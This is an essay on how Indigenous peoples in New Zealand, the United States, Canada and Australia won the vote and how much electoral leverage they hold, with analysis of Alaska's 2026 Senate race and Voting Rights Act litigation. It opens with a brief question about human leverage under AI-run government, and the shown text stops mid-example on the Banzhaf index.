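# Indigenous votes and population as political leverage, and whether humans would keep an equivalent under AI-run government

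## Outnumbered peoples and how they got the vote

An indigenous people is one that descends from the inhabitants of a territory before colonisation and still identifies as a distinct people. The definition needs both criteria, because descent alone would include anyone with one distant ancestor and no tie to a community, and identification alone would let anybody join. A settler state is one founded by colonists whose descendants and later immigrants came to outnumber the indigenous population. The standard examples are New Zealand, the United States, Canada and Australia. These were also the only countries to vote against the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007, though each has since endorsed it.

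The Indigenous share of the population varies among the four countries. Māori make up roughly 17.5 per cent of New Zealand's population, according to *New Maori generation seeks to reshape New Zealand's political landscape*, in The Straits Times. Statistics Canada counted 1.8 million First Nations, Métis and Inuit people in its 2021 census, about 5 per cent of the country, and the Australian Bureau of Statistics put Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people at 3.8 per cent of Australia's population in the same year. In the 2020 United States census, 1.1 per cent of people gave American Indian or Alaska Native as their only race, and 2.9 per cent gave it alone or with another. Jones and Grange (2024), in *Voting on Tribal Lands*, put the share of them living on federally recognised tribal lands at only 13 per cent. The Indigenous share is much higher in some places than nationally. About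 one in five of Alaska's voters is Indigenous, the largest proportion in any state, according to Mother Jones (2026).

Leverage is the ability to change what a government does because the government would lose something by refusing. Suppose that refusing a demand would cut a government's chance of staying in office by Δ, that it values office at V, and that it values not granting the demand at C. It has a reason to grant the demand when ΔV is larger than C. The right to vote does not by itself determine any of these quantities. After Native citizens won the right to vote in Arizona in 1948, whether a governor needed to care about their votes depended on how close the race was and whether they might support either side.

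By Mother Jones' count, Native Americans have held 29 of the more than 20,000 seats filled in Congress since 1789. The seven Native members due to sit together from January 2027 are a record. Seven members out of 535 can speak, sit on committees and bargain, but their votes decide a bill only when the other members divide almost evenly. A people can also have leverage without a vote, as the Māori tribes that could field armed men did in the early 1860s, before Māori had any members of Parliament.

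If artificial intelligence (AI) systems came to do most of the work for which governments now depend on people, citizens would still have their votes, but it is unclear how much influence those votes would give them. Indigenous peoples in settler states have long been in a loosely similar position, since they vote in countries whose governments could usually manage without them. Their history is therefore some evidence about whether humans could keep comparable leverage under a government run through AI systems, and about what might happen to that leverage if AI systems could also vote.

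### Four countries, 1867 to 1962

New Zealand acted first. The 1852 statute that set up its Parliament let only men with enough property vote, which excluded most Māori men because, as Taonui explains in *Ngā māngai*, most Māori property was communal. In 1867 Parliament created four Māori seats, which it meant to abolish after five years, and let every Māori man aged 21 or over vote for them. It did not extend the vote to all Pākehā (European) men until twelve years later. Women of both peoples got the vote in 1893. The 1867 seats gave Māori votes less weight than European ones. Each Māori seat represented about 12,500 people and each European seat about 3,500, so at the European ratio Māori would have had fourteen seats.

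The Indian Citizenship Act of June 1924 granted citizenship to all Native Americans born in the United States who were not already citizens, but Congress left voting rules to the states. A majority were already citizens through treaties, land allotment, marriage or service in the First World War. Several states continued to deny Native people the vote. According to Jones and Grange, some states disenfranchised Native people who paid no state taxes, and others required Native people to cut ties with their tribal nations.

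The remaining bars of this kind came down mostly between 1948 and 1957:

- **Arizona.** The state's Supreme Court had ruled in 1928 that Indians on reservations were "persons under guardianship", whom the state constitution barred from voting along with the insane. Frank Harrison and Harry Austin, of the Fort McDowell reservation, persuaded the same court to overrule itself in *Harrison v. Laveen* in July 1948.
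- **New Mexico.** A few weeks later federal judges struck down a clause against "Indians not taxed" in *Trujillo v. Garley*. The plaintiff, Miguel Trujillo, was a teacher from Isleta Pueblo and a former Marine. The judges observed that any other citizen could vote in New Mexico without having paid a cent in tax.
- **Maine.** Voters amended the state constitution in 1954 to remove a similar exclusion.
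- **Utah.** State law treated people on reservations as non-residents. The Utah Supreme Court upheld the law in 1956, and the legislature repealed it in 1957, while an appeal was before the U.S. Supreme Court.

Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, which put state election rules under federal oversight. According to Jones and Grange, Native voters gained little from it until 1975, when Congress added Section 203. That section requires election materials and spoken help in minority languages, including Indigenous ones, wherever enough voters have limited English.

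In Canada "enfranchisement" also meant losing legal status as an Indian, which explains much of the suspicion that First Nations people later felt towards the ballot. Under the Gradual Civilization Act of 1857 and the Indian Act of 1876, an Indian man who became enfranchised lost his band membership and treaty payments along with his status, and his wife and children lost theirs too. In return he became an ordinary subject who might vote. Almost nobody applied, and in nearly twenty years officials enfranchised only one man, Elias Hill, under the 1857 Act. In 1920 Parliament gave the government power to enfranchise people against their will. It withdrew that power two years later and brought it back in a weaker form in 1933.

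The rule had exceptions. Indian men in eastern Canada who met a property test could vote in federal elections from 1885 until Parliament repealed the measure in 1898, and veterans of the First World War could vote without losing status. In 1950 Parliament offered the vote to people on reserves who waived their tax exemption. On 1 July 1960, all status Indians gained the federal vote without having to give up their status or tax exemption.

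In 1902, Australia's Parliament barred any "aboriginal native" of Australia from the federal rolls, unless the Constitution already protected that person's vote. It also barred natives of Asia, Africa and the Pacific islands except New Zealand, so a Māori living in Sydney could vote while most Aboriginal people could not. In 1949 Parliament admitted Aboriginal people who had served in the armed forces or could already vote in their state, and in 1962 it admitted all Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. Queensland was the last state to give them the vote, in 1965. The 1967 referendum, which many Australians remember as giving Aboriginal people the vote, changed only the census count and the federal government's power to make laws for them. Enrolment remained voluntary for Indigenous Australians until 1984, though it was compulsory for others.

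### Why governments gave it

Economists have two well-known theories of why people with power share the vote, both about workers and the poor in Europe. In one, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. In their account, elites could not simply pay the poor off instead, because they could not commit to keep paying once the danger had passed.

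A stripped-down version of the model makes the logic visible. Let T be the most that the elite can hand over in a year, R the value of a revolution to the poor, q the chance that the poor can organise one in any later year, and β (a number below 1) the weight that people put on next year's income relative to this year's. An elite that keeps power will pay only in dangerous years, so the best promise that anyone would believe is worth

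T + βqT/(1 − β).

If R is larger than this, the promise fails. Giving the poor the vote raises the value to T/(1 − β), because they can then vote themselves the transfer every year. Oddly, an occasional threat produces the vote more readily than a constant one, because when q is high the elite expects to have to pay anyway, which makes its promise believable.

The theory depends on the new voters being able to vote themselves the transfer. British workers could hope to do so because there were enough of them to shift the middle of the electorate, but a people outnumbered four to one cannot. Even if they have the vote, the majority can take back next year whatever it conceded this year, so the vote does not solve the problem it is meant to solve in the model. This seems a serious difficulty for applying the theory to any indigenous minority, whether or not the minority was threatening.

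Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico's *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) explains the extension of the vote without relying on a threat. When the electorate is small, politicians win by buying particular groups with patronage. As it grows, they must spread their favours over more voters, until public works that serve everyone become the cheaper way to win. Members of the elite who get little of the patronage will therefore favour a wider suffrage. Lizzeri and Persico explain Britain's nineteenth-century reforms this way, along with the spending on water and sewers that followed. This theory also has trouble explaining why a small group would get the vote, since adding one voter to every hundred hardly alters the cost of patronage. A looser version is still plausible, in which one faction of the elite may enfranchise a group because it expects to gain votes or seats over another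 faction.

Historians of indigenous policy more often explain the vote as pacification or assimilation. A government that wants to pacify a people offers them a place inside its institutions so that they will stop fighting it from outside. One that wants to assimilate them expects the vote to help absorb them into the majority. Pacification overlaps with concession to a threat, but a concession has to be worth something to the people who receive it, while pacification can give them little of value.

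The Māori seats of 1867 are the best test, because the motives are on record and the threat was real. In the preamble to the Act, Parliament said that the tenure of Māori land had kept nearly all Māori off the rolls and that a temporary measure would better protect their interests. There were also other motives. The North Island had been at war for much of the decade, and the British regiments were leaving. Donald McLean, who introduced the bill, had spent years negotiating with the tribes for the government. Some members wanted to reward the tribes that had fought for the Crown and draw in those that had fought against it. North Island politicians had their own motive, since the gold rushes were bringing the South Island more people and more seats, and three of the four Māori seats would be in the north. There was also a fear that Māori voters might come to decide the result in some northern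 electorates. The Native Land Court, which Parliament had set up in 1865, was turning communal land into individual titles, and Māori who held these could pass the ordinary property test. Keith Sorrenson's history of Māori representation, written for New Zealand's Royal Commission on the Electoral System (1986), is the usual starting point for this record.

More than one explanation fits part of what happened in 1867. The bargaining between north and south was a loose form of competition within the elite, and the threat helps to explain the timing. But Acemoglu and Robinson's theory is about commitment, and four temporary seats in a House of more than seventy could not commit the colonists to anything. Pacification better explains the terms of the grant, which conceded little and capped Māori influence well below their share of the population.

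Almost no evidence supports the threat explanation for the later grants. The 1920 US census counted about 244,000 Indians in a country of 106 million, and the last of the Indian wars had ended a generation earlier. In Canada in 1960 and Australia in 1962, the newly enfranchised made up around one per cent of the population or less. Assimilation is much better documented as a motive. Duncan Campbell Scott, who ran Canada's Department of Indian Affairs, told a parliamentary committee in 1920 that he meant to continue until no Indian in the country remained outside the body politic. In 1961, the year before the vote, Australia's federal and state ministers agreed on a policy under which Aboriginal people would come to live as other Australians did.

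Assimilation does not fully explain Canada's change in 1960, because Parliament was giving up the rule that had made voters surrender their status. Prime Minister John Diefenbaker gave another reason, that the change would remove any suggestion, anywhere in the world, that race put some Canadians in a lower category than others. None of the four explanations covers this concern for reputation, which also seems a plausible motive for Australia in the same years. Military service mattered too. It won exemptions for veterans in Canada and Australia, and it made it awkward to turn away men like Trujillo.

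The later grants all posed little risk to the governments that made them. In the terms used above, Δ was close to zero when each government gave the vote, and a government that had expected otherwise might well have waited. We should therefore expect the vote to have brought little leverage at first, though this could have changed later as populations grew, elections tightened or voting rules were revised. New Zealand's Māori seats, originally created for five years, still exist.

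### Those who refused

Some of the people these governments gave the vote to did not want it. The Haudenosaunee, or Six Nations, are a confederacy of the Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga, Seneca and Tuscarora nations, with communities in the United States and Canada. Many of them hold that they are citizens of their own nations, which are allied to the two countries by treaty and subject to neither. They trace this relationship to the Two Row Wampum, a belt of white shell beads with two purple rows. The rows represent a ship and a canoe travelling side by side down the same river, with neither crew steering the other's vessel.

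On that understanding, the Citizenship Act of 1924 was an imposition, and voting in an American election would mean joining another nation's political community. Clinton Rickard, a Tuscarora chief, wrote in his autobiography that "our citizenship was in our own nations" and objected that Congress had made Indians citizens whether or not they wished it.

Events in Canada that same year strengthened the argument. Deskaheh, a Cayuga leader from the Grand River territory in Ontario, had gone to Geneva in 1923 to ask the League of Nations to hear the Six Nations as a state. In the autumn of 1924 the Canadian government removed the hereditary council at Grand River and installed an elected one. Because elections had been used to replace their government, many who stayed loyal to the hereditary chiefs would not take part in them. Citizenship also brought duties. When Warren Green, an Onondaga, argued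 in 1941 that the United States had no right to draft him, a federal appeals court ruled that the 1924 Act had made him a citizen. The Six Nations were willing to fight as long as they did so as an ally, and the following year their representatives declared war on the Axis powers in their own name.

One objection to abstaining is that it gives up real influence and the government may not even notice. Many Native voters see no contradiction in voting because, as Jones and Grange point out, they are citizens of both their tribes and the United States and can vote in the elections of each. The disagreement is over whether voting concedes the state's authority over the voter. If it does, the voter trades a claim to stand outside the majority's authority for a very small share in its decisions, which could be a bad bargain for an outnumbered people even if the share is real. Canada's old enfranchisement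 law made this exchange explicit. When First Nations people got the vote without conditions in 1960, many still suspected that they would lose their treaty rights, and the government had to assure them that they would not.

### Barriers that remain in the United States

For Native Americans who do want to vote, much of the difficulty is practical. Jones and Grange report that the election office is more than 100 miles away for voters on the Pyramid Lake Reservation in Nevada and in the Utah part of the Navajo Nation. Many homes on tribal lands have no house number or street name, so a voter's address may be a direction and a distance from a highway marker. Postal carriers often do not serve these homes, so people share post office boxes, but several jurisdictions will not mail ballots to a box.

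Missing addresses can also cause voters to lose their registration. When election officials suspect that a voter has moved, they send a confirmation notice, and they can eventually remove a voter who does not answer it from the roll. Gall and Stout (2026), in *Obstacles Persist*, studied this process in 30 counties where Native Americans are more than a quarter of the population. Undeliverable mail prompted 87 per cent of the notices sent there in 2024, compared with 11 per cent nationally, and 90 per cent of the notices went unanswered, compared with 59 per cent nationally. People whose registration has lapsed often cast provisional ballots, which officials set aside until they can check eligibility. Officials in these counties rejected 40.8 per cent of such ballots in 2024, compared with 24.9 per cent nationally.

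Some figures have improved. The provisional rejection rate in the same counties was down from 65.8 per cent in 2020, and total rejections, from registrations to ballots, fell from 7,474 to 5,176 over the four years. But new registrations also fell, by 59 per cent, so officials had fewer to reject. Gall and Stout wrote for the Native American Rights Fund, which represents tribes in voting cases, but their data come from the federal government's survey of election offices.

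It is harder to say how much all this lowers turnout, and the two main estimates differ widely. Jones and Grange used coordinates in voter files from 21 states to identify which voters lived on tribal lands. They found that turnout in federal elections from 2012 to 2022 averaged 11 percentage points lower on tribal lands than elsewhere. Brewer (2024), in *New study shows voting for Native Americans is harder than ever*, breaks this gap down into 7 points in midterms and 15 in presidential years. Without Alaska, where the geographic data are poor, the average gap is 15 points. In 2020 alone, equal turnout would have meant roughly 160,000 more votes. Gall and Stout found a gap of only 4 to 5 points in presidential years and about 1 point in 2022.

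Most of the difference probably comes from the unit of measurement. Gall and Stout counted whole counties, where about half of the residents are not Native, and they call their figure the most conservative available. Jones and Grange's tribal lands are also mixed, at 53 per cent Native, so their average may understate the gap for Native voters too. When they sorted tribal lands by population, turnout in presidential elections was 33 percentage points lower where more than 80 per cent of eligible voters were Native than where fewer than 20 per cent were. The link between Native share and turnout remained after they controlled for income, age and education. Neither pair of researchers could tell why any one person didn't vote, because a voter file doesn't distinguish a Mohawk who refuses on principle from a Navajo who has no car.

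On election day in November 2026, a federal judge ruled that South Dakotans could wear clothing with a Native-vote message at the polls (Bartoo-Smith, 2026, *South Dakota judge rules Native vote apparel allowed at polls*). The larger legal fight is over district maps. A legislature can weaken a group's votes by packing them into one district or splitting them among several, and the main federal protection against this has been Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. In 1980 the Supreme Court read that section as covering only deliberate discrimination, but two years later Congress amended it so that discriminatory results alone could violate it.

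On 29 April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), largely returned to the earlier standard. It held, by six votes to three, that a state breaks Section 2 only when the evidence supports a strong inference that it drew its districts to give minority voters less opportunity because of their race. The justices also tightened each step of the test that lower courts had used since 1986. Plaintiffs must now offer an alternative map drawn without using race as a criterion, and the map must meet all the state's legitimate aims, including its political goals. They must still show that the minority and the majority vote as opposing blocs, but must also show that party loyalty does not explain the split. Past discrimination now counts for much less. The Associated Press (2026), in *Supreme Court sends closely watched Native American voting rights decision back to lower court*,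 called the result a very high standard.

North Dakota's tribes were among the first affected by the change. After a four-day trial in 2023, a federal court had found that the state's 2021 legislative map denied Native voters an equal opportunity to elect representatives of their choice. According to the Native American Rights Fund's *Tribes Forced to Re-argue their Successful Challenge of Discriminatory Map* (2026), the court noted that Native Americans held two state House seats and no Senate seats under that map. Either map proposed by the Turtle Mountain Band of Chippewa Indians and the Spirit Lake Tribe would have yielded three House seats and one Senate seat. The judge ordered a new map in early 2024.

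North Dakota appealed and won on a different point. In May 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit ruled that private plaintiffs could not enforce Section 2 through the federal civil rights statute the tribes had relied on, according to a memorandum of the North Dakota Legislative Assembly. Two years earlier, in an Arkansas case, the same court had held that only the Attorney General could enforce the section. Private plaintiffs have brought most Section 2 suits, and together the two rulings nearly ended tribes' ability to sue under the section in the circuit's seven states, including the Dakotas. On 18 May 2026, in *Turtle Mountain Band of Chippewa Indians v. Howe*, the U.S. Supreme Court set the 2025 ruling aside and told the appeals court to reconsider the case in light of *Callais*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. She wrote that the only issue in the case was who may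 sue, which *Callais* had not addressed, and that she would have reversed the ruling outright.

The tribes' success was brief. On 7 July the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, in *Turtle Mountain Band of Chippewa Indians v. Howe* (2026), threw out the 2023 trial judgment as well, because it rested on what was "now an incorrect legal framework". The state then asked the district court to end the case, calling it "manifestly obvious" that no viable claim remained, according to *ND Says High Court Ruling Sinks Tribes' VRA Claims* (Owens, 2026). On 28 August the tribes sought leave to file a new complaint alleging that the legislature meant to discriminate and sorted voters by race in breach of the Constitution. A constitutional claim also avoids the dispute over who may enforce Section 2. *Tribes Urge ND Court To Keep Voting Map Claims Alive* (Hanson, 2026) reports that a week later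 they urged the court to reject the state's request.

None of this changed the district lines for the 2026 election, because North Dakota has to settle its maps by the December before an election year, as Buffalo's Fire explained in *North Dakota says VRA ruling won't change map case*. For later elections, much depends on whether the tribes can separate race from party, because after *Callais* a state has a defence under Section 2 if it packs or splits Native voters because of how they vote rather than because of their race. Jamie Azure, who chairs the Turtle Mountain Band, insists that the map "is about race, not party politics", in a statement published by the Native American Rights Fund.

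## When a small group's votes decide an election

District maps don't affect races for governor or U.S. senator, because the whole state votes as one district. Most claims that Native Americans decided an election are about these statewide races.

A voter, group or party is pivotal if switching sides would change the result. A group's votes may decide who wins a seat, the seat may decide which party has a majority in the legislature, and that majority may decide whether a bill passes. Suppose that a group has a 30 per cent chance of deciding a Senate race, that the seat then has a 10 per cent chance of deciding who controls the Senate, and that control then has a 50 per cent chance of deciding whether a bill passes. The chance that the group's votes decide the bill is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1.5 per cent. This figure can understate the group's influence, because a candidate who wants the seat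 may promise the group something even if the seat is unlikely to decide control of the Senate. But she may have little power to keep that promise if her party is in the minority.

The arithmetic for a single seat is simple. Let N be the number of eligible voters in the group, t the share of them who vote, and p the share of those who back the first of two candidates. The group's net contribution to that candidate is

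N × t × (2p − 1).

A group of 50,000 eligible voters with 40 per cent turnout casts 20,000 ballots. If 75 per cent of those ballots go to one candidate and the rest to her opponent, she gets 15,000 votes and her opponent gets 5,000, a net gain of 10,000 for her. If she won by fewer than 10,000 votes, she would have lost had the group stayed home or split evenly. Had the group reversed its split, her margin would have fallen by 20,000.

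### Alaska in 2026 and 2024

Mary Peltola, a Yup'ik Democrat from Bethel in western Alaska, beat Republican Senator Dan Sullivan in November 2026. She will be the first Alaska Native in the U.S. Senate. Hanson (2026) reports in *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes* that the certified count was 144,583 to 132,022, a margin of 12,561 votes.

Alaskans cast 290,483 ballots, according to The Nome Nugget's *Alaska certifies midterm election, Sullivan concedes Senate race*. Alaska Natives make up a fifth of the state's population, according to KYUK's *Early numbers show signs of strong Alaska Native turnout, advocates say* (2026). If they also cast a fifth of the ballots, a split of 60.8 to 39.2 in Peltola's favour would have supplied her whole margin. Their share of the ballots was probably smaller, because Native turnout has been low for decades. Michelle Sparck,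 who directs the mobilisation group Get Out the Native Vote, told KYUK that only about 30 per cent of Alaska Native voters took part in 2024. The table assumes that a fifth of Alaska's 605,433 registered voters, about 121,000 people, are Native, and varies their turnout.

| Native turnout | Native ballots | Share Peltola needed for these ballots to supply her margin |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36,300 | 67.3% |
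| 40% | 48,400 | 63.0% |
| 48% (the state average) | 58,100 | 60.8% |

Nobody has published a count of how Alaska Natives voted across the state. The best substitute is the result in House District 39, on the Bering Strait and the lower Yukon, where most voters outside the town of Nome are Native. Peltola won 73.17 per cent of the vote there, with turnout at 41.74 per cent. Her share ranged from just over half in Diomede, Elim, Koyuk and Shaktoolik to 95.73 per cent in Savoonga. Sullivan and two minor candidates shared the remaining 26.83 per cent, so she led him by at least 46 points. The district cast 1.5 per cent of Alaska's ballots and supplied about a sixth of her margin.

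If Native voters throughout Alaska had turned out and split their votes as District 39 did, they would have given Peltola a net 23,400 votes, and she would have lost among everyone else by about 10,900. This estimate is rough because many Alaska Natives live in Anchorage and may vote differently from people in Savoonga, and because the rolls include people who have left the state. But she would still have lost among everyone else if her share of the Native vote had been several points lower than in District 39.

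It matters whether those voters might have behaved otherwise. There are many reports of higher turnout in 2026:

- **Klukwan.** Fifty of the village's 70 registered voters took part, the highest rate of any precinct in the state. The tribal council's campaign consisted of a flyer the day before, according to KYUK's *Klukwan had Alaska's highest turnout for the general election* (2026).
- **Bethel.** By late afternoon on election day the town had already passed its total of 1,156 votes in the 2024 presidential election, counting early and unverified ballots, as KYUK's *'I just feel proud.' Bethel voters flock to midterm election polls* (2026) describes.
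- **Anchorage.** More than 2,500 people voted early at the city hall, across the street from the annual convention of the Alaska Federation of Natives.

Turnout in mostly Native rural communities rose from the previous midterm, according to HeadTopics' *Alaska's 2026 midterm election turnout is the highest in state history* (2026), but turnout in District 39 was still about six points below the state average. On the assumptions above, Peltola did not need the increase, because she would have won by about 6,000 votes even if Native turnout had been only 30 per cent, with the same split.

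The way Native voters divided seems to have mattered more. Bill Hill, an independent endorsed by the Democratic Party, ran for Alaska's only U.S. House seat on the same day. He is also Alaska Native, of Dena'ina Athabascan descent. In District 39 he won 52.18 per cent of first choices to 33.07 for the Republican, Nick Begich, but he lost statewide. WFTV's *Republican Nick Begich wins reelection to Alaska's US House seat* puts the final count at about 51.4 to 48.7. If Native voters had given Peltola only Hill's 19-point lead, she would have lost by about 1,200 votes. This comparison slightly overstates her advantage over Hill, because a prisoner in New York who ran as a Democrat took 11 per cent of the district's House vote, some of which might otherwise have gone to Hill.

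Native votes were probably necessary for Peltola's win but far from sufficient. NPR's *Mary Peltola flips Alaska's Senate seat into Democrats' column* stresses the unpopularity of President Trump, who had carried the state by 13 points two years earlier, and voters' anger over prices and the Iran war. Mother Jones points out that she also had to win over independents and wavering Republicans. Her slogan, "Fish, family, freedom", suited both audiences because the collapse of the salmon runs threatens Yup'ik villages and worries the rest of a fishing state. A retired teacher who shared Senator Dan Sullivan's name took 4,767 votes, but he did not decide the election. Peltola, who denied allegations that her campaign had helped recruit him, would still have won by nearly 7,800 votes if all of his had gone to the senator.

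Peltola's seat did not decide who controlled the Senate. Democrats won 56 of the 100 seats, and would have had 55 if Sullivan had been re-elected. If the Senate keeps requiring 60 votes to end debate on most bills, Democrats will not be able to pass much alone, and the president can veto what does pass. Before the election, AP (2026) described Peltola as central to the Democrats' plans to retake the chamber, and candidates and outside groups spent more than $150 million on the race, over $500 for each ballot cast. Parties make their promises before they know the margin, so a group's leverage during a campaign depends on how close the parties expect the race to be, and the group loses some of that leverage once the votes are counted.

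In her previous race, in 2024, Peltola lost her House seat to Begich by 7,876 votes, according to KTOO's *Alaska election results are official* (2024). Turnout fell statewide, but more sharply in the four northern and western districts. District 40, which covers the North Slope and the Northwest Arctic, cast 28 per cent fewer ballots than in 2020, compared with about 6 per cent fewer statewide. The Nome Nugget's *House District 39 bucks Alaska-wide trend by voting for Harris* reports that the polling place in the village of Wales stayed shut until officials found a replacement worker in the late afternoon, and that eight people voted there.

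If Native turnout in 2024 was 30 per cent, as Sparck estimated, and Native voters divided as District 39 did in 2026, each extra point of Native turnout would have brought Peltola about 570 net votes. Turnout of 44 per cent, still below the state average of 55.8 per cent, would have saved her seat. On these figures, Native turnout made more difference in the race she lost than in the one she won.

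### Close races in other states

Four earlier contests are the usual examples of Native votes deciding an American election. All four winners were Democrats.

| Race | Winner | Margin | What the win decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota, Senate, 2002 | Tim Johnson | 524 | The seat only; Republicans took the Senate anyway |
| Montana, Senate, 2006 | Jon Tester | 3,562 | The seat and, with others, control of the Senate |
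| North Dakota, Senate, 2012 | Heidi Heitkamp | 2,936 | The seat only; Democrats held 55 seats with their independent allies |
| Arizona, president, 2020 | Joe Biden | 10,457 | The state only; Biden would have won without it |

The clearest case is South Dakota's 2002 Senate race. Senator Tim Johnson, a Democrat, trailed the Republican John Thune until late returns arrived from Shannon County, on the Pine Ridge Reservation of the Oglala Lakota. Democrats had run a large registration drive on the reservations, and the county voted for Johnson by 2,856 to 248, a lead about five times his statewide margin. At that split, Thune would have won if about 620 fewer people had voted in the county. That is a fifth of those who did, and a drop of that size would have been quite ordinary there. Two years later Thune ran against the state's other senator, Tom Daschle. Daschle also carried Pine Ridge heavily,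 but his lead there was not enough, and Thune won by 4,508 votes.

In Montana about 6 per cent of residents were Native in 2006. If Native voters cast 4 per cent of the ballots, roughly 16,000, a 61 to 39 split in Tester's favour would have been enough to produce his winning margin, and the precincts on the state's seven reservations favoured him by much more than that. His win also helped give Democrats and their allies 51 Senate seats. Without it the Senate would have divided evenly, and Vice President Dick Cheney would have broken ties for the Republicans. Montana therefore comes closest of the four to a case where Native votes decided a majority. Even so, President George W. Bush kept his veto, and voters in Virginia, where Democrats narrowly won another Senate seat that year, could equally claim to have delivered the majority.

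North Dakota shows that a group can face new obstacles to voting after it decides a seat. Heitkamp won more than three-quarters of the vote in Sioux and Rolette counties, which include much of the Standing Rock and Turtle Mountain reservations. A few months later, the Republican legislature tightened the state's voter identification law so that people without accepted identification could no longer vote by signing a sworn statement. Supporters called the law a safeguard against fraud. It required identification showing a residential address, which many homes on reservations do not have. When the courts let the address rule apply in 2018, tribes issued new identification cards and Native turnout rose sharply, but Heitkamp lost by about 11 points. South Dakota's legislature had also passed an identification law the year after Johnson's win. The timing does not prove a motive, but it suggests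 that a group that has just decided an election may want more protection than its votes provide.

The best evidence on turnout comes from Arizona. The Associated Press found that precincts on the Navajo and Hopi reservations cast nearly 60,000 ballots in 2020, up from about 42,500 in 2016. Those precincts voted roughly 80 to 20 for Biden. At that split, the increase alone gave him about 10,500 net votes, almost exactly his margin in the state. But turnout rose across Arizona that year, so a fair comparison would also have to remove the increase among his opponents.

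Most Native Americans live outside tribal lands, where precinct results cannot separate their votes from their neighbours'. Claims about "the Native vote" in a state therefore usually combine reservation results with a guess about Native voters elsewhere. This gap is hard to fill with surveys. A national exit poll in 2024 put Trump's share of the Native vote at about two-thirds, but its sample was a few hundred people, and critics said it had missed the reservations. Precincts on the Navajo Nation still favoured the Democrats that year.

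A Native candidate can win an election without Native votes deciding it. Peggy Flanagan, a citizen of the White Earth Nation of Ojibwe, won a Senate seat in Minnesota in 2026. At most about one Minnesotan in forty is Native. If Native voters cast 1.5 per cent of the ballots and split 80 to 20 in her favour, they added 0.9 percentage points to her margin, so she would have won without them unless the race was very close. In New Mexico, where Deb Haaland of Laguna Pueblo ran for governor the same year, roughly one resident in ten is Native. If Native voters cast a tenth of the ballots there and split the same way, they would add 6 points to a candidate's margin, enough to decide many statewide races.

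### Everyone in a close election was decisive

One objection to all these cases is that any group larger than the margin can make the same claim. In 2024 Alaskans voted on whether to repeal their system of open primaries and ranked-choice voting, and repeal failed by 737 votes. The villages of the Bering Strait voted clearly to keep the system, so they can be said to have decided the result, but so can the nurses or the people over seventy who opposed repeal. Biden won Arizona in 2020 by 0.3 per cent of the vote, and dozens of groups each gave him several times that many votes. If all these groups were decisive, calling any one of them decisive seems to add little.

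One reply is that a group has leverage only if its turnout or its choice could plausibly have changed. Politicians have no reason to bargain with people who would turn out and vote the same way whatever they were offered, even though those votes contribute to the margin. A rough check is to measure how much a group's behaviour varies between elections or between races on the same ballot. At Pine Ridge, turnout varied enough to reverse the result in 2002. In District 39, the Democratic-backed candidate's share varied by 21 points between two races on the same day.

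This reply does not answer the example of left-handed voters, whose votes presumably vary as much as anyone's. To have leverage, a group must also be able to act together, so that a politician who disappoints it can expect to lose many of its votes at once. Tribes have governments, and Alaska Natives also have regional corporations and a statewide federation that holds a convention attended by candidates. These organisations can present a demand, and their members can see whether a politician met it. A group without such organisations may decide elections repeatedly and get nothing for it, because no one can tell what it wanted.

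Adding both conditions reduces the number of groups that count as "decisive", but still leaves more than one. Suburban Republicans who abandoned Trump in Arizona also had a choice, and they had their own organisations. Credit for a close result cannot be divided into shares that add up to 100 per cent. Native voters can defensibly be described as one of several groups whose behaviour could have changed the result, which gives a candidate enough reason to care about them.

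### Loyalty and the captured vote

If everyone knows how a group will vote, politicians have less reason to compete for it. Paul Frymer, a political scientist, developed this idea in *Uneasy Alliances* (1999), a book mostly about Black Americans and the two main parties. A captured vote is a bloc so loyal to one party that neither party gains by courting it. Its own party assumes that it has no acceptable alternative, and the other party has given up on winning it. Frymer adds that both parties compete for white swing voters and fear that openly supporting a minority's demands will drive those voters away.

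The net-vote formula helps to show what loyalty costs. If a party's efforts raise the group's turnout by a small amount Δt and its support by Δp, the party's gain is approximately

N(2p − 1)Δt + 2NtΔp.

The party comes out ahead only if the net votes it gains from the group exceed B, the net votes it loses elsewhere by making the effort. In a group of 100,000 eligible voters with 40 per cent turnout, one more percentage point of support adds 800 net votes, because each voter who switches adds a vote to one side and removes one from the other. One more point of turnout adds 800 if the group divides 90 to 10 in the party's favour, but only 200 if it divides 60 to 40.

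In a captured group Δp is close to zero, so the group's only remaining leverage is turnout. Members can still threaten to stay home, and the more loyal they are, the more votes their party would lose. But staying home helps the candidate most of them like least. A party can also raise turnout without conceding anything on policy, by providing drivers, phone banks and registration tables, whereas winning over people inclined to vote for the other side usually means offering them something. This may explain why a reservation can get a great deal of attention just before an election and very little afterwards.

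The degree to which Native Americans are a captured vote varies from place to place. Pine Ridge, at 92 per cent Democratic, looks like Frymer's description, but Alaska does not. In 2024, every Bering Strait precinct backed Peltola, yet most voters in Elim, Shaktoolik and Koyuk chose Trump for president. Alaska Natives also helped the Republican Lisa Murkowski keep her Senate seat in 2010, when she ran as a write-in candidate after losing her party's primary. Native corporations paid for much of the advertising on her behalf. A Republican in Alaska can therefore hope to win Native votes, but can also lose them.

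Alaska's voting system probably strengthens this position. The top four candidates in an open primary advance to the general election, whatever their party, and voters rank them. If nobody wins a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the last-place candidate and transfer those ballots to the voters' next choices. A Republican who has no hope of winning a village's first-choice votes may therefore still want its second-choice votes. In 2026, 71.24 per cent of voters in District 39 voted to keep the system, compared with 53.82 per cent statewide.

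Frymer's argument has limits too. A loyal bloc can influence its party's primaries, where the other party's hostility is irrelevant, and it can gain power as the party's officeholders come to include its members. A group that moved between parties just to seem available might lose those advantages. If one party offers more, voting for it every time is sensible, even though it weakens the group's position when it asks for anything further.

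### Measuring power among parties

A similar gap between numbers and influence appears inside legislatures. The Banzhaf index measures it by counting, for each member, the possible coalitions that have a majority but would lose it if that member left. A member's index is its count divided by the sum of all members' counts. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, proposed the index in 1965, and the British scientist Lionel Penrose had worked out a closely related measure in 1946.

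A hypothetical parliament has 100 seats, with 51 needed for a majority, and three parties that each vote as a bloc. Party C has five seats throughout.

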